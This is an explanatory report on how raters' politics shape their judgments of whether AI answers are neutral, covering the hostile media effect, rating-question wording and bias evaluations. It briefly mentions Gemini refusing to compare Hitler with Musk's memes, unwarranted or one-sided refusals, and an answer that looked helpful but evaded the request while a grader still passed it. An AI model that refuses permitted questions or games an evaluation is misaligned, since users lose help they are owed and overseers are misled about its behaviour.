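# How Raters' Politics Shape Their Judgments of Whether AI Answers Are Neutral

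## What raters are asked when they judge an AI answer's neutrality

Raters are people who read an AI system's answers and judge them against a question or guideline, usually for pay, for a company or research team. On political topics, they are often asked to judge neutrality, meaning whether an answer takes a side. Researchers combine the raters' judgments into a score for the system. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, so these judgments can change how the next version writes. But raters have their own political views, and a supporter and an opponent of gun control may disagree about which side the same paragraph helps.

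The wording of the rating question matters too. American pollsters have asked for decades whether the country should keep the death penalty or abolish it. This is a contested question: large groups disagree on it because of their values and not only because of the facts. Two people can accept the same figures on wrongful convictions and still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. Suppose that three AI systems reply as follows (the answers are invented):

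- Answer A: "The United States should abolish the death penalty. Courts convict innocent people, and nobody can reverse an execution."
- Answer B: "Opponents say that courts make mistakes and that an execution is final. Supporters say that some murders deserve death and that victims' families deserve justice. People weigh these concerns differently."
- Answer C: "I can't discuss the death penalty."

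Slant is the degree to which a text favours one side of a contested question. Answer A is heavily slanted. Perceived slant is the slant a rater reports, which may differ from slant measured in other ways. Bias is a looser term. In AI research it usually means slant in the same direction across many questions, rather than in a single answer, which could be slanted by accident. In ordinary speech it is also an accusation, so a rater asked whether an answer "is biased" may have either meaning in mind.

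An answer is balanced if its text presents the case for each side, which B does and the other two do not. An answer is neutral if it favours no side, though how to test for that is disputed. Answers often have both properties, but C is arguably neutral without being balanced. B would be balanced without being neutral if it ended with a sentence noting that most democracies have given up executions. That sentence is true and both cases would still be there, but the answer would now favour abolition.

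C, a refusal, favours nobody when judged alone. But Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a system is biased if it refuses only one side's requests. A rater who sees only one answer could not detect this bias.

### Five ways to put the question

The most direct approach is to ask which party an answer favours. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in a large American study of perceived slant. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that raters compared answers, said which was more biased (or both, or neither), and then gave the direction of the bias. The result is a perceived slant towards Democrats or Republicans. Answer A never mentions a party, so the rater has to know or guess which party is associated with abolition. The reply therefore depends on both the rater's reading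 of the text and their picture of American politics.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides. Its survey used four other forms of the question. Participants read an answer and rated their agreement with a set of statements on a five-point scale.

The statement "This AI response is biased against my view" lets raters report only bias against their own side. An opponent of the death penalty can recognize that an answer is slanted against the death penalty and still truthfully disagree with the statement, because the slant favors their view.

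Rating the statement "This AI response is fair" involves judging what each side deserves. Someone who thinks there is no decent case for executions may find A fair and B too generous to the other side. One participant rejected a two-sided answer on school vouchers with the words "There are not two sides of this coin." On average, participants' agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower when it gave both sides than when it argued only their own. A fairness question therefore barely distinguishes A from B among people who already agree with A.

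"I approve of this AI response" is the broadest of the four. A rater's answer can reflect slant, but also clarity, tone, length, distrust of AI or agreement with the conclusion. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal can have no slant and still not get as much approval as possible, which is probably true of C. This breadth makes it less useful for measuring slant in particular. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall similarly told Fox Business that likes and dislikes of chatbot answers are a useful signal but don't show whether slant influenced them.

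The statement "This AI response includes my view" measures coverage. It is close to a test of balance, except that each rater checks only for their own side's view. Everybody should agree with the statement for response B, only opponents of the death penalty should agree for response A, and nobody should agree for response C. However, a rater could still agree if a response included their view in order to belittle it.

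Stray and colleagues found that agreement with all their statements, including a fifth about whether the AI summarised the issue well, rose and fell together, though the statement about bias against one's own view had the weakest link to the rest. They conclude that the statements reflect one underlying attitude, and they cite research on news credibility in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also formed a single factor. This is good evidence that raters do not draw the fine distinctions that the wordings invite, but weaker evidence that the wordings are interchangeable. Participants marked all the statements on one screen about the same answer, which tends to make their replies more alike, and none of the statements asked which side the answer favoured. A strong correlation over thousands of ordinary answers is also compatible with exceptions such as C, where ratings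 of slant and approval should differ.

Researchers also choose whether to group raters by party or by side, meaning their position on the issue at hand. The two can differ, since a Republican may well oppose executions. Stray and colleagues asked each participant for a position on four of twenty issues, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative replies. When they mapped the replies, the death penalty was among the issues that lined up worst with the general liberal-conservative divide. Grouping raters by party would therefore put many people from both sides of the death penalty debate in each group, and a finding that the two parties agree about A or B could hide a sharp disagreement between the sides.

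### Why governments and companies want a measure

These distinctions gained legal weight on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Federal agencies may buy only models whose developers follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order includes no test for compliance with either principle. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so people who disagree about that subject are likely to disagree about whether the order itself is neutral.

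In December, the White House budget office set out some of the procedure in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. An agency may ask a vendor for the methods and results of its bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. A Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026) applies the requirement to that department's purchases. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, which in effect makes every civil servant with a chatbot a rater, guided only by the wording of the principles.

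The companies had by then published evaluations of their own, and these rely largely on AI models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 marks each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
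- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposed political positions. The main score reflects whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Answer A could pass by that standard if the system writes an equally good case for keeping the death penalty when asked. Some non-answers could also pass. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, which also graded the answers, sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one answer sounded helpful but never engaged with the request.

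Brookings complains in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that outsiders cannot tell how the companies built these evaluations or whether a developer could game them. Stray and colleagues add that the companies do not test human judgments or rigorously define words such as "balance" and "neutral". The criticism about secrecy applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. The criticism about definitions is harder to answer, and Anthropic itself concedes that nobody agrees on what political bias is or how to measure it.

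The results of counting arguments can depend heavily on the test conditions, though it looks like a more objective method. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer gave only one side's case. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, then varied the conditions for another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Post had found only left-leaning arguments in 43.3% of that model's answers, and the replication found them in 38.0% with the same set-up. The figure fell to 16.7% without the word limit, to 9.3% without any of the Post's background instructions, and to zero when fringe questions were also left out. Models often present only one side when limited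 to a sentence or two, but mention both when given more space.

### Human perception as the reference

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) argues that the public should judge whether AI answers are neutral. Contested issues have no ground truth to check an answer against, he writes, so the useful thing to measure is how the public perceives the answer, because that determines whether people will trust AI on politics. He also sees two problems with companies using their own models as graders. First, a model that absorbed a slant in training may fail to detect it, and in his team's research the models' judgments often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Second, the public is unlikely to believe grades a company gives itself.

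The main argument for using AI models as graders is that they are consistent, though graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic found that two models from different companies agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The humans may have agreed less often because they were careless or because their politics differed. If their politics differed, their disagreements contain information, and using two models that grade alike would lose it.

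Hall names several limits to judging neutrality by users' perceptions. Users may see a false answer as neutral or a true one as slanted, he told Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. A carefully neutral tone can also favour the status quo. Hall recalls that when a user asked Google's Gemini in 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, it declined to choose. He therefore reserves neutrality for questions that depend on competing values or mixed evidence, though someone still has to decide which questions those are.

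Fisher and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that complete neutrality does not exist. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that this idea already endorses certain values, such as tolerance and civility, and that a moderate view is still a political view. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger, so C is not neutral either. Nor can anyone verify neutrality, whether it concerns the consequences of an answer, which are uncertain, or the intent of whoever made the decision, which nobody can fully know. Training data and human feedback also carry biases, and because a model's output varies from one run to the next, a system that is neutral on average can still slant a particular answer.

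They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and accept that it comes in degrees. They list eight techniques, four of which apply to single answers. Refusal produces answer C, which is clear and treats viewpoints alike but is useless to the person who asked. Avoidance offers a related fact instead of an answer, but even stating the current share of a budget spent on schools can look like approval of that share. Reasonable pluralism produces answer B, but it makes answers longer, invites disagreement about which views are reasonable, and risks treating weak claims as equal to strong ones. The fourth technique allows a slanted answer like A but labels its slant. The other four techniques apply to whole systems or to the market. A system can give every user the same answers, match each user's politics, or publish a description of its own leanings, and a market can offer a variety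 of models.

The argument that neutrality is impossible is strongest against the idea of a fixed neutral point that an engineer could find without consulting anybody. It is weaker against a standard based on how people on each side judge an answer, since a survey can measure those judgments and some answers will do better than others. The soundness of that standard depends on the raters. Fisher and colleagues treat the subjectivity of neutrality as the core of the problem, because what looks neutral from one political position may look biased from another.

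How often that happens is an empirical question. An opponent and a supporter of the death penalty might both call B balanced, or each might find it tilted towards the other's side. The opponent may also not notice that A is slanted, since the slant matches their own view. If raters fail in either way, researchers have to decide who should be in the pool and how to combine ratings from people who see the same answer differently.

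## The hostile media effect: seeing fair text as biased against one's own side

People with strong views often see even-handed coverage of an issue as biased against their own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. If it applies to AI answers, even the two-sided answer B could draw complaints from both sides of the death penalty debate.

Nearly all the evidence on the hostile media effect comes from news, and the research grew out of a puzzle raised by a study of views on the death penalty. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same pair of studies, which had mixed results on whether executions deter crime. Each group accepted the evidence that suited it and criticized the rest, and the two groups ended up further apart. The researchers called this biased assimilation. The puzzle was that partisans often complain about balanced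 news, when by the same logic they should find support for their views in it.

### The Beirut experiment

For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper telephoned 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 presidential election. About two thirds said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. But these voters were judging whatever coverage they had happened to read or watch, so some may have been right. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the campaign was over.

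The researchers next tried a much angrier dispute. In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television reported at length on how far Israel was to blame. Over the following weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, including members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Sixty-eight of the 144 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The partisans already disagreed about the event, with pro-Israeli students assigning Israel 22% of the responsibility on average and pro-Arab students 57%.

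All the students watched the same six news segments, 36 minutes in total, usually in small groups of mixed opinion. Then they answered questions about what they had seen.

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
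| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Both partisan groups saw the same broadcasts as biased against their own side. They even disagreed about how many references to Israel were favourable. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side, which suggests that the groups were sincere. Someone who complains about the press only to win better treatment has no reason to believe that the coverage is having this effect.

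The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because the researchers had no independent measure of the broadcasts' slant. The neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every question. Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage leaned against Israel and that the pro-Arab students misjudged it more. American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time, so students who thought of themselves as neutral may have leaned that way too. Also, the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two groups.

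### Absolute and relative forms

The Beirut result shows the absolute form of the effect, in which each side sees a text as biased against itself. In the relative form, both sides see slant in the same direction, but the side that the text hurts sees more of it. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer traces the relative form to a 2001 paper by Gunther and three colleagues, who wanted a term that also covered news that is not neutral. The relative form is likely to be more useful for AI answers, since few of them will be exactly neutral.

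A simple model covers both forms. Put slant on a scale from −3 (strongly favours Democrats) to +3 (strongly favours Republicans), with 0 favouring neither. Let *t* be the text's slant. Let *h* be the hostile shift, which is the distance by which a rater's perceived slant moves away from the rater's own side. Let *g* be −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican. Then:

perceived slant = *t* − *h* × *g*

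With a hostile shift of 0.5, the model gives these ratings:

| Text's slant (*t*) | Democrat reports | Republican reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Each sees bias against their own party (absolute form) |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Only the Republican sees any slant |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Both see a Democratic slant, the Republican more of it (relative form) |

The two raters' scores always differ by 2*h*, which is one point here. The absolute form appears when the text's slant is smaller than the hostile shift, and the relative form appears when the slant is larger. The two forms may therefore have the same cause.

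In the middle row, a Democrat reads a text that favours Democrats and reports that it is neutral. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media* treats this as the more troubling side of the relative form, because people will fail to recognize bias that agrees with them. In the model, the same shift that makes a fair text look hostile also makes a mildly friendly text look fair, so the result doesn't require any special blindness to slant that favours the rater's own side.

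### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is that both sides shift by the same amount, which can't be confirmed from the partisans' ratings alone. Measured from the "fair" point of 5, the pro-Israeli students' average Beirut rating was −2.1 and the pro-Arab students' was +1.7. If both groups shifted equally, each shifted by 1.9 points and the coverage's true slant was −0.2, almost perfectly fair. But the neutral students' average was −1.2. If they were right about the slant, the pro-Israeli students shifted by only 0.9 points and the pro-Arab students by 2.9.

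An AI company would face the same problem. Suppose Democrats shift by 0.2 and Republicans by 0.8. A perfectly even answer would then get +0.2 from Democrats and −0.8 from Republicans, for an average of −0.3. It would seem to favour Democrats even though the pool had equal numbers from each party.

The model also treats all members of a party alike. On an issue such as the death penalty, where party doesn't reliably predict a rater's side, *g* should stand for side instead, with a value near zero for a rater who has no firm view. The model assumes that the shift is the same for fair texts and propaganda, too. This can't hold at the ends of the scale. If a text's true slant is −3, a Republican can't rate it −3.5, because the scale stops at −3. Finally, the model assumes that a text has a true slant, which is what people dispute on contested questions. One can still use the model without believing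 in a true slant by letting *t* stand for whatever the two sides' ratings have in common, but then it can't be used to tell who is mistaken.

Finally, the formula has no term for who wrote the text. The experiments on sources below suggest that this is a serious omission.

### How large the effect is

Perloff's 2015 review of thirty years of this research describes scores of experiments and surveys that found the effect in many settings. The best-known estimate of its size comes from Hansen and Kim, who combined 34 studies in 2011. Krismer reports that they found an average correlation of *r* = 0.296 between people's side and the bias they saw, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.367. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.09, so side accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in perceived bias.

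Krismer criticizes this analysis for combining unlike studies. Some of the 34 studies asked about the news in general, so people on opposite sides may have had different coverage in mind. Others measured how much bias people saw but not its direction. Krismer's own analysis kept only studies in which two opposed groups rated the same material on a scale from bias for one side to bias for the other. That left 46 comparisons from 23 studies, with an average effect of *g* = 0.67 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). This *g*, which is unrelated to the *g* in the model, is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. Hansen and Kim's figure converts to about 0.62, so the stricter rules hardly changed the estimate.

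An effect of 0.67 is noticeable but leaves plenty of overlap between the two sides' ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each side, the two will differ in the expected direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The one-point gap in the worked example above is an effect of the same size if ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

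The Beirut experiment's effect of 2.24 was the largest of Krismer's 46, and at that size the expected order would hold for about 94% of pairs. The lowest was −0.49, meaning that partisans saw the text as friendlier to their own side. About 80% of the variation was between studies, and later studies tended to find smaller effects. Because the results differ so much, their average is of little use for predicting how people will judge a new kind of text, such as a chatbot's answer.

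Krismer also found a larger average for the absolute form (0.83) than for the relative form (0.35), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It would be a mistake to read much into the difference anyway. The thesis counted a comparison as absolute if the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, and a wide gap is more likely to straddle the midpoint than a narrow one. This sorting would produce a similar difference even if fair and slanted texts provoked the same shift.

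### Involvement

The contrast between the failed election studies and the Beirut experiment suggests that people have to care about an issue before they see hostile bias. The Beirut data also support this, because within both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side (the correlations were 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students). Emotional involvement was also correlated with seeing more bias, but more weakly. The students who felt most strongly also tended to claim the most knowledge (the correlation was 0.74), so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

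The meta-analyses differ on whether involvement strengthens the effect. Hansen and Kim found larger effects among more involved people, and involvement was the only factor in their analysis that made a significant difference. Krismer found no significant difference, and the average effect was smaller in studies with highly involved participants (0.62) than in the rest (0.81). The two analyses defined involvement differently. Hansen and Kim counted members of interest groups as highly involved and randomly chosen participants as less so. Krismer objected that a randomly chosen person may care a great deal about a prominent issue, and instead classified studies by whether the researchers had kept only people with strong opinions. Both measures are crude. Comparisons between people who watched the same broadcast seem more trustworthy, though the Beirut correlations come from only 95 partisans.

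The hostile media effect may be weaker among paid AI raters. A person who rates forty answers on forty topics for an hourly wage probably cares less about most of those topics than a member of a campaigning student group cares about the Middle East. A company might want to recruit raters who know an issue well, since they can spot a missing argument. But if the pattern in the Beirut study holds, those raters will also disagree most about which way the answer leans.

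### The source and its reach

In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food identical information, presented to some as a newspaper story and to others as a student's essay. UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* identifies the two sides as biotechnology researchers and members of a food cooperative that opposed modified food. Neutral readers found the article fair. Biotechnology researchers thought the newspaper version was biased against modified food, while cooperative members thought it was biased in favor. The effect disappeared when participants thought they were reading a student's essay.

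When the text was presented as a student essay, the two camps no longer saw it as hostile. On some measures they even thought it favoured their own view, much as partisans on the death penalty had found support in mixed evidence in 1979. In Krismer's figures, the gap between the camps was 0.81 standard deviations for the newspaper story and 0.12 for the essay.

Gunther and Schmitt explain this by the size of the audience. A newspaper may influence thousands of strangers, and partisans worry about what those strangers will conclude, whereas hardly anyone reads a student essay. Gunther and Liebhart ran a similar experiment in 2006, and Krismer's figures for it look similar, at 0.50 and 0.55 when the text seemed to have a wide audience and 0.02 and −0.16 when it did not.

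The evidence that reach matters is weaker across the whole literature. Krismer found only five comparisons with a low-reach source, from three studies. The average effect in those comparisons was 0.20, against 0.71 for high-reach sources, and the difference was just short of significance after correction. Two of the three studies were Gunther's, and the third, by Brubaker, found effects of about 0.5 whatever the reach. A newspaper and a student also differ in more than audience size. Readers may suspect a newspaper of having an agenda, or hold a professional to a higher standard than a student.

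It's hard to say whether an AI answer is more like the essay or the newspaper. Only one person reads it, in a private conversation, so it might seem as harmless as the essay. But the same system answers many other people, and a rater who keeps that in mind may judge the answer more as they would a newspaper's front page. Instructions to "rate this reply to a user" and to "rate how this system talks to the public about abortion" might well produce different hostile shifts for the same text, but none of these experiments tested such instructions.

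### Does the effect carry over to AI?

In *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski ran two American experiments with 1,197 participants in total. Everyone read the same article, supposedly from *USA Today*, with balanced arguments for and against gun regulation. Only the byline varied, crediting a human journalist, an AI, or both. In both experiments, participants saw less hostile bias when they thought an AI alone had written the article. Crediting a journalist and an AI together made little difference.

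The researchers had expected the effect to be weaker for AI text than for a journalist's, on the theory that people assume machines have no political agenda. They had also expected the reduction to be largest among people who already liked AI, but it appeared only among people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI. That fits the theory badly, since people who like AI should be the most likely to think it impartial. The experiments still show that the word "AI" on a text can change how hostile it seems. The effect was weaker for AI text, but the experiments don't show that it was absent.

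The byline in those experiments named no company or country. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) takes up national loyalty, describing an experiment in China in which a chatbot corrects climate misinformation that has a geopolitical angle. The chatbot is either foreign or domestic, and either shows its evidence or does not, with a separate control group. This design lets researchers test whether people see a correction as more hostile when it comes from a rival country's chatbot, and whether visible evidence offsets that. The experiment is closer to the newspaper and essay comparison than to the Beirut experiment because it varies the source, not the audience's side.

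In the United States, the relevant loyalties are mostly partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, a quarter read a general message that AI systems can be biased, and the other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Half of that last group also saw details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

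The researchers could present the same company to either party as an opponent using only true details about Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

Afterwards, participants said whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. Among those who saw no message, most had no strong opinion, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. Each partisan warning made members of both parties more likely to see bias against their own party, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

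This shows how easily beliefs about an AI's politics can change, but it is only indirect evidence of a hostile media effect. Participants judged ChatGPT as a whole, not a particular text. Some of those who had just read that it was biased may have repeated what they were told. In the group without a message, Republicans reported more hostile bias, which could be because ChatGPT leans left, because Republicans have a larger hostile shift, or because they had already heard politicians call AI "woke". A single question about ChatGPT's overall bias cannot distinguish these explanations.

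The stronger warning also made ChatGPT less persuasive. Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The general warning about bias made almost no difference. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. A rater who distrusts a system may likewise read its answers more closely and find more to object to, while scrutinizing a trusted system's answers less.

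### Whether rewording helps

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether the slant raters see comes entirely from the raters, which would make rewriting an answer pointless. They used ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They chose headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy and had an AI model rewrite them in two ways.

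In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones. One headline called an executive order an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act and a "license to discriminate". The new version called it a "criticism" and a "permission to discriminate". Among the 176 conservative participants, ratings of anti-conservative bias fell by only 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which could easily be chance, and trust did not improve.

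In the second experiment, the model could also reframe the claim. It called the order a "stance" that people "viewed as permitting discrimination", which presented the accusation as an opinion. This time, conservatives' ratings of bias against their side fell by 0.34 points, and their trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The improvement was no smaller among strong conservatives and was greatest among people who distrusted the media.

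So partisans respond to the text as well as to their own loyalties. In terms of the model, reframing reduced *t*, and the ratings changed with it. Reframing may have worked partly by changing the content. When other conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the word swaps. An AI company that tries to sound neutral by adding "critics say" to everything might also change the content, since some of what critics say is true.

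The 172 liberals in the second experiment saw no more bias against liberals in the reframed headlines than in the originals, and trusted the reframed ones slightly more. This is encouraging, but like the statement "biased against my view" in the survey by Stray and colleagues, the question could not detect slant in the rater's favour or a reduction in that slant. Asking which side the headline favoured would have measured both, and would also have let the researchers estimate the hostile shift.

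The word swaps may still have had a small effect that people notice only when they can compare the two versions. When a separate group of 100 conservatives read both versions side by side, they rated the milder ones as less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. That difference equals about 0.22 points on the 0-to-6 scale, roughly the largest effect that the first experiment's margin of error allowed. This suggests that raters can detect finer differences in slant when they compare AI answers side by side, but that separate ratings are closer to the experience of users, who rarely see two versions of an answer.

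Simulating the raters to save money would have misled a developer. Feroz and Kunst asked an AI model to answer as each of the 176 conservatives, and the simulated answers showed a drop of 0.44 points for the word swaps that real conservatives had barely noticed.

### Hiding the source from raters

Readers in these experiments rated the same text differently depending on who they thought wrote it. So a rater who knows that an answer came from ChatGPT, or from Elon Musk's Grok, is partly rating the company. If the goal is to measure the text's slant, raters shouldn't know which system wrote it. AllSides, which rates the bias of news outlets, hides the outlets' names in its blind surveys for a similar reason.

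Hiding the company's name does not remove the hostile shift, because raters still have a side on issues such as gun control. They also still have some idea of the source. Some of Gunther and Schmitt's participants saw a text as favouring their own side, but they believed a student had written it, so it was not anonymous to them. Raters who get an unlabelled answer will probably guess that an AI wrote it, and may recognize a particular chatbot by its style. Researchers can ask raters at the end to guess the source, then check whether those who name the same company give similar ratings.

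It can also be useful to show raters the chatbot's name, because users know which chatbot they are talking to and blind ratings may not predict whether they will find it fair. This matters if the aim is to learn whether the public trusts a system on politics, which is what Hall cares about, since that trust depends partly on the system's reputation.

The best approach is to test the same answers with and without the company's name, assigning raters at random to see it or not. Suppose Republicans rate an answer at −0.5 without the name and −1.1 with it. The difference of 0.6 comes from their opinion of the company, and rewriting the answer would not address it directly. The remaining −0.5 could be slant in the text, the raters' own hostile shift, or both. Democrats' ratings of the same unlabelled answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

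The federal reporting system described earlier has no such comparison. Civil servants who report a biased output know which product they are using and may have read about its owner's donations, so their complaints will reflect the company's reputation as well as the text.

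## Why raters disagree: motives, prior beliefs and different standards

Democratic and Republican raters can split over an AI answer because they see what they want to see, but a split can also have other causes. A company that gets the cause wrong may pay for a remedy that does nothing. Members of each party readily believe that the other side sees what it wants to see. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 American visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Members of both parties thought it fitted their opponents much better.

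Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Ziva Kunda argued in an influential 1990 review that people look for reasons that would convince an impartial observer, which limits what they can believe, but that they search harder for reasons supporting the conclusion they want. In experiments Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published in 2006, people rated arguments for their own side as stronger and, given the choice, preferred to read them.

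Applying the theory to neutrality requires specifying what the rater wants to be true. A supporter of the death penalty might want to find support in the two-sided answer B, and so see B as friendly. The hostile media experiments mostly found the opposite. The theory could still explain this, because calling a text biased gives the reader an excuse to ignore its uncomfortable points.

Three other explanations need no such motive:

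| Explanation | How the raters differ | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | They want different conclusions | They disagree even if they start with the same information, but less when they have a reason to be accurate |
| Prior beliefs | They expected different things before reading | They disagree even when trying hard to be accurate, but less as they share more evidence |
| Different standards | They require different things of a fair answer | They agree about what the answer contains, but not about whether it is fair |
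| Scale use | They attach different numbers to the same perception | They differ in the same way about every answer, including those whose slant nobody disputes |

### How two honest raters can disagree

Suppose two raters are about to read an answer that is either balanced or slanted against them. One has heard for years that the company's chatbot is hostile to people like them, and thinks it 80% likely that the answer is slanted. The other has had good experiences with the chatbot and puts the chance at 20%. Both notice that the answer includes their side's best argument. They agree that this is twice as likely in a balanced answer as in a slanted one.

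Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in light of evidence, is simplest to apply using odds. The first rater starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is slanted. The evidence halves them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The second rater's odds start at 1 to 4 and fall to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. Both raters read the evidence correctly and both moved towards "balanced". But if the company asks for a yes or no, only the first rater will call the answer slanted.

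The two raters would give the same yes-or-no verdict only after three independent clues of the same strength, when the first would be at 33% and the second at 3%. A short answer may not contain that many.

If the first rater dismisses the clue because they want the answer to be slanted, they stay at 80% instead of moving to 67%. Motive accounts for that difference, and the rest of the disagreement comes from where the two raters started. A company that sees only the final ratings can't separate these parts. Even if it knew what each rater believed beforehand, it would also need to know how strong the clue really was. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, identify this as a central obstacle to detecting motivated reasoning with realistic political information.

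### The dispute over matched information

Researchers usually test for partisan bias by giving people information that is identical except for which side it helps. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, for example, each side criticised the same research methods more when it disliked the result. In a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more when they believed their own party in Congress supported it.

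Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of this kind, with over 18,000 participants. The average correlation between the information's political convenience and people's evaluation of it was 0.245, so convenience explained about 6% of the variation in evaluations. The effect was almost the same among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). They left out Taber and Lodge's experiments because the essays for the two sides differed in content, and one side's essays might have been better.

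Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that this isn't necessarily irrational. Someone with good reason to believe that executions deter murder also has reason to be suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the objection confuses what people believe after reading a study with how good they think the study is. Earlier beliefs should affect only the first. Otherwise people would accept whatever agreed with them and reject the rest, and no evidence could change their minds. For this reason, the 2018 analysis used only experiments that asked people to evaluate the new information itself.

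This reply is too strong. Suppose that half of all deterrence studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A reader can't tell which kind a given study is, and thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder. If the study finds deterrence, the reader should raise the chance that it is sound from 50% to 62%. If it finds no deterrence, they should lower that chance to 29%. The reader therefore judges identical methods very differently without wanting either result. They are still open to evidence, because a study that finds no deterrence lowers their belief in deterrence from 80% to 57%.

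Ditto et al. have better examples, in which earlier beliefs seem to have little bearing on the judgment:

- People were more willing to accept an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote when it was for their own candidate.
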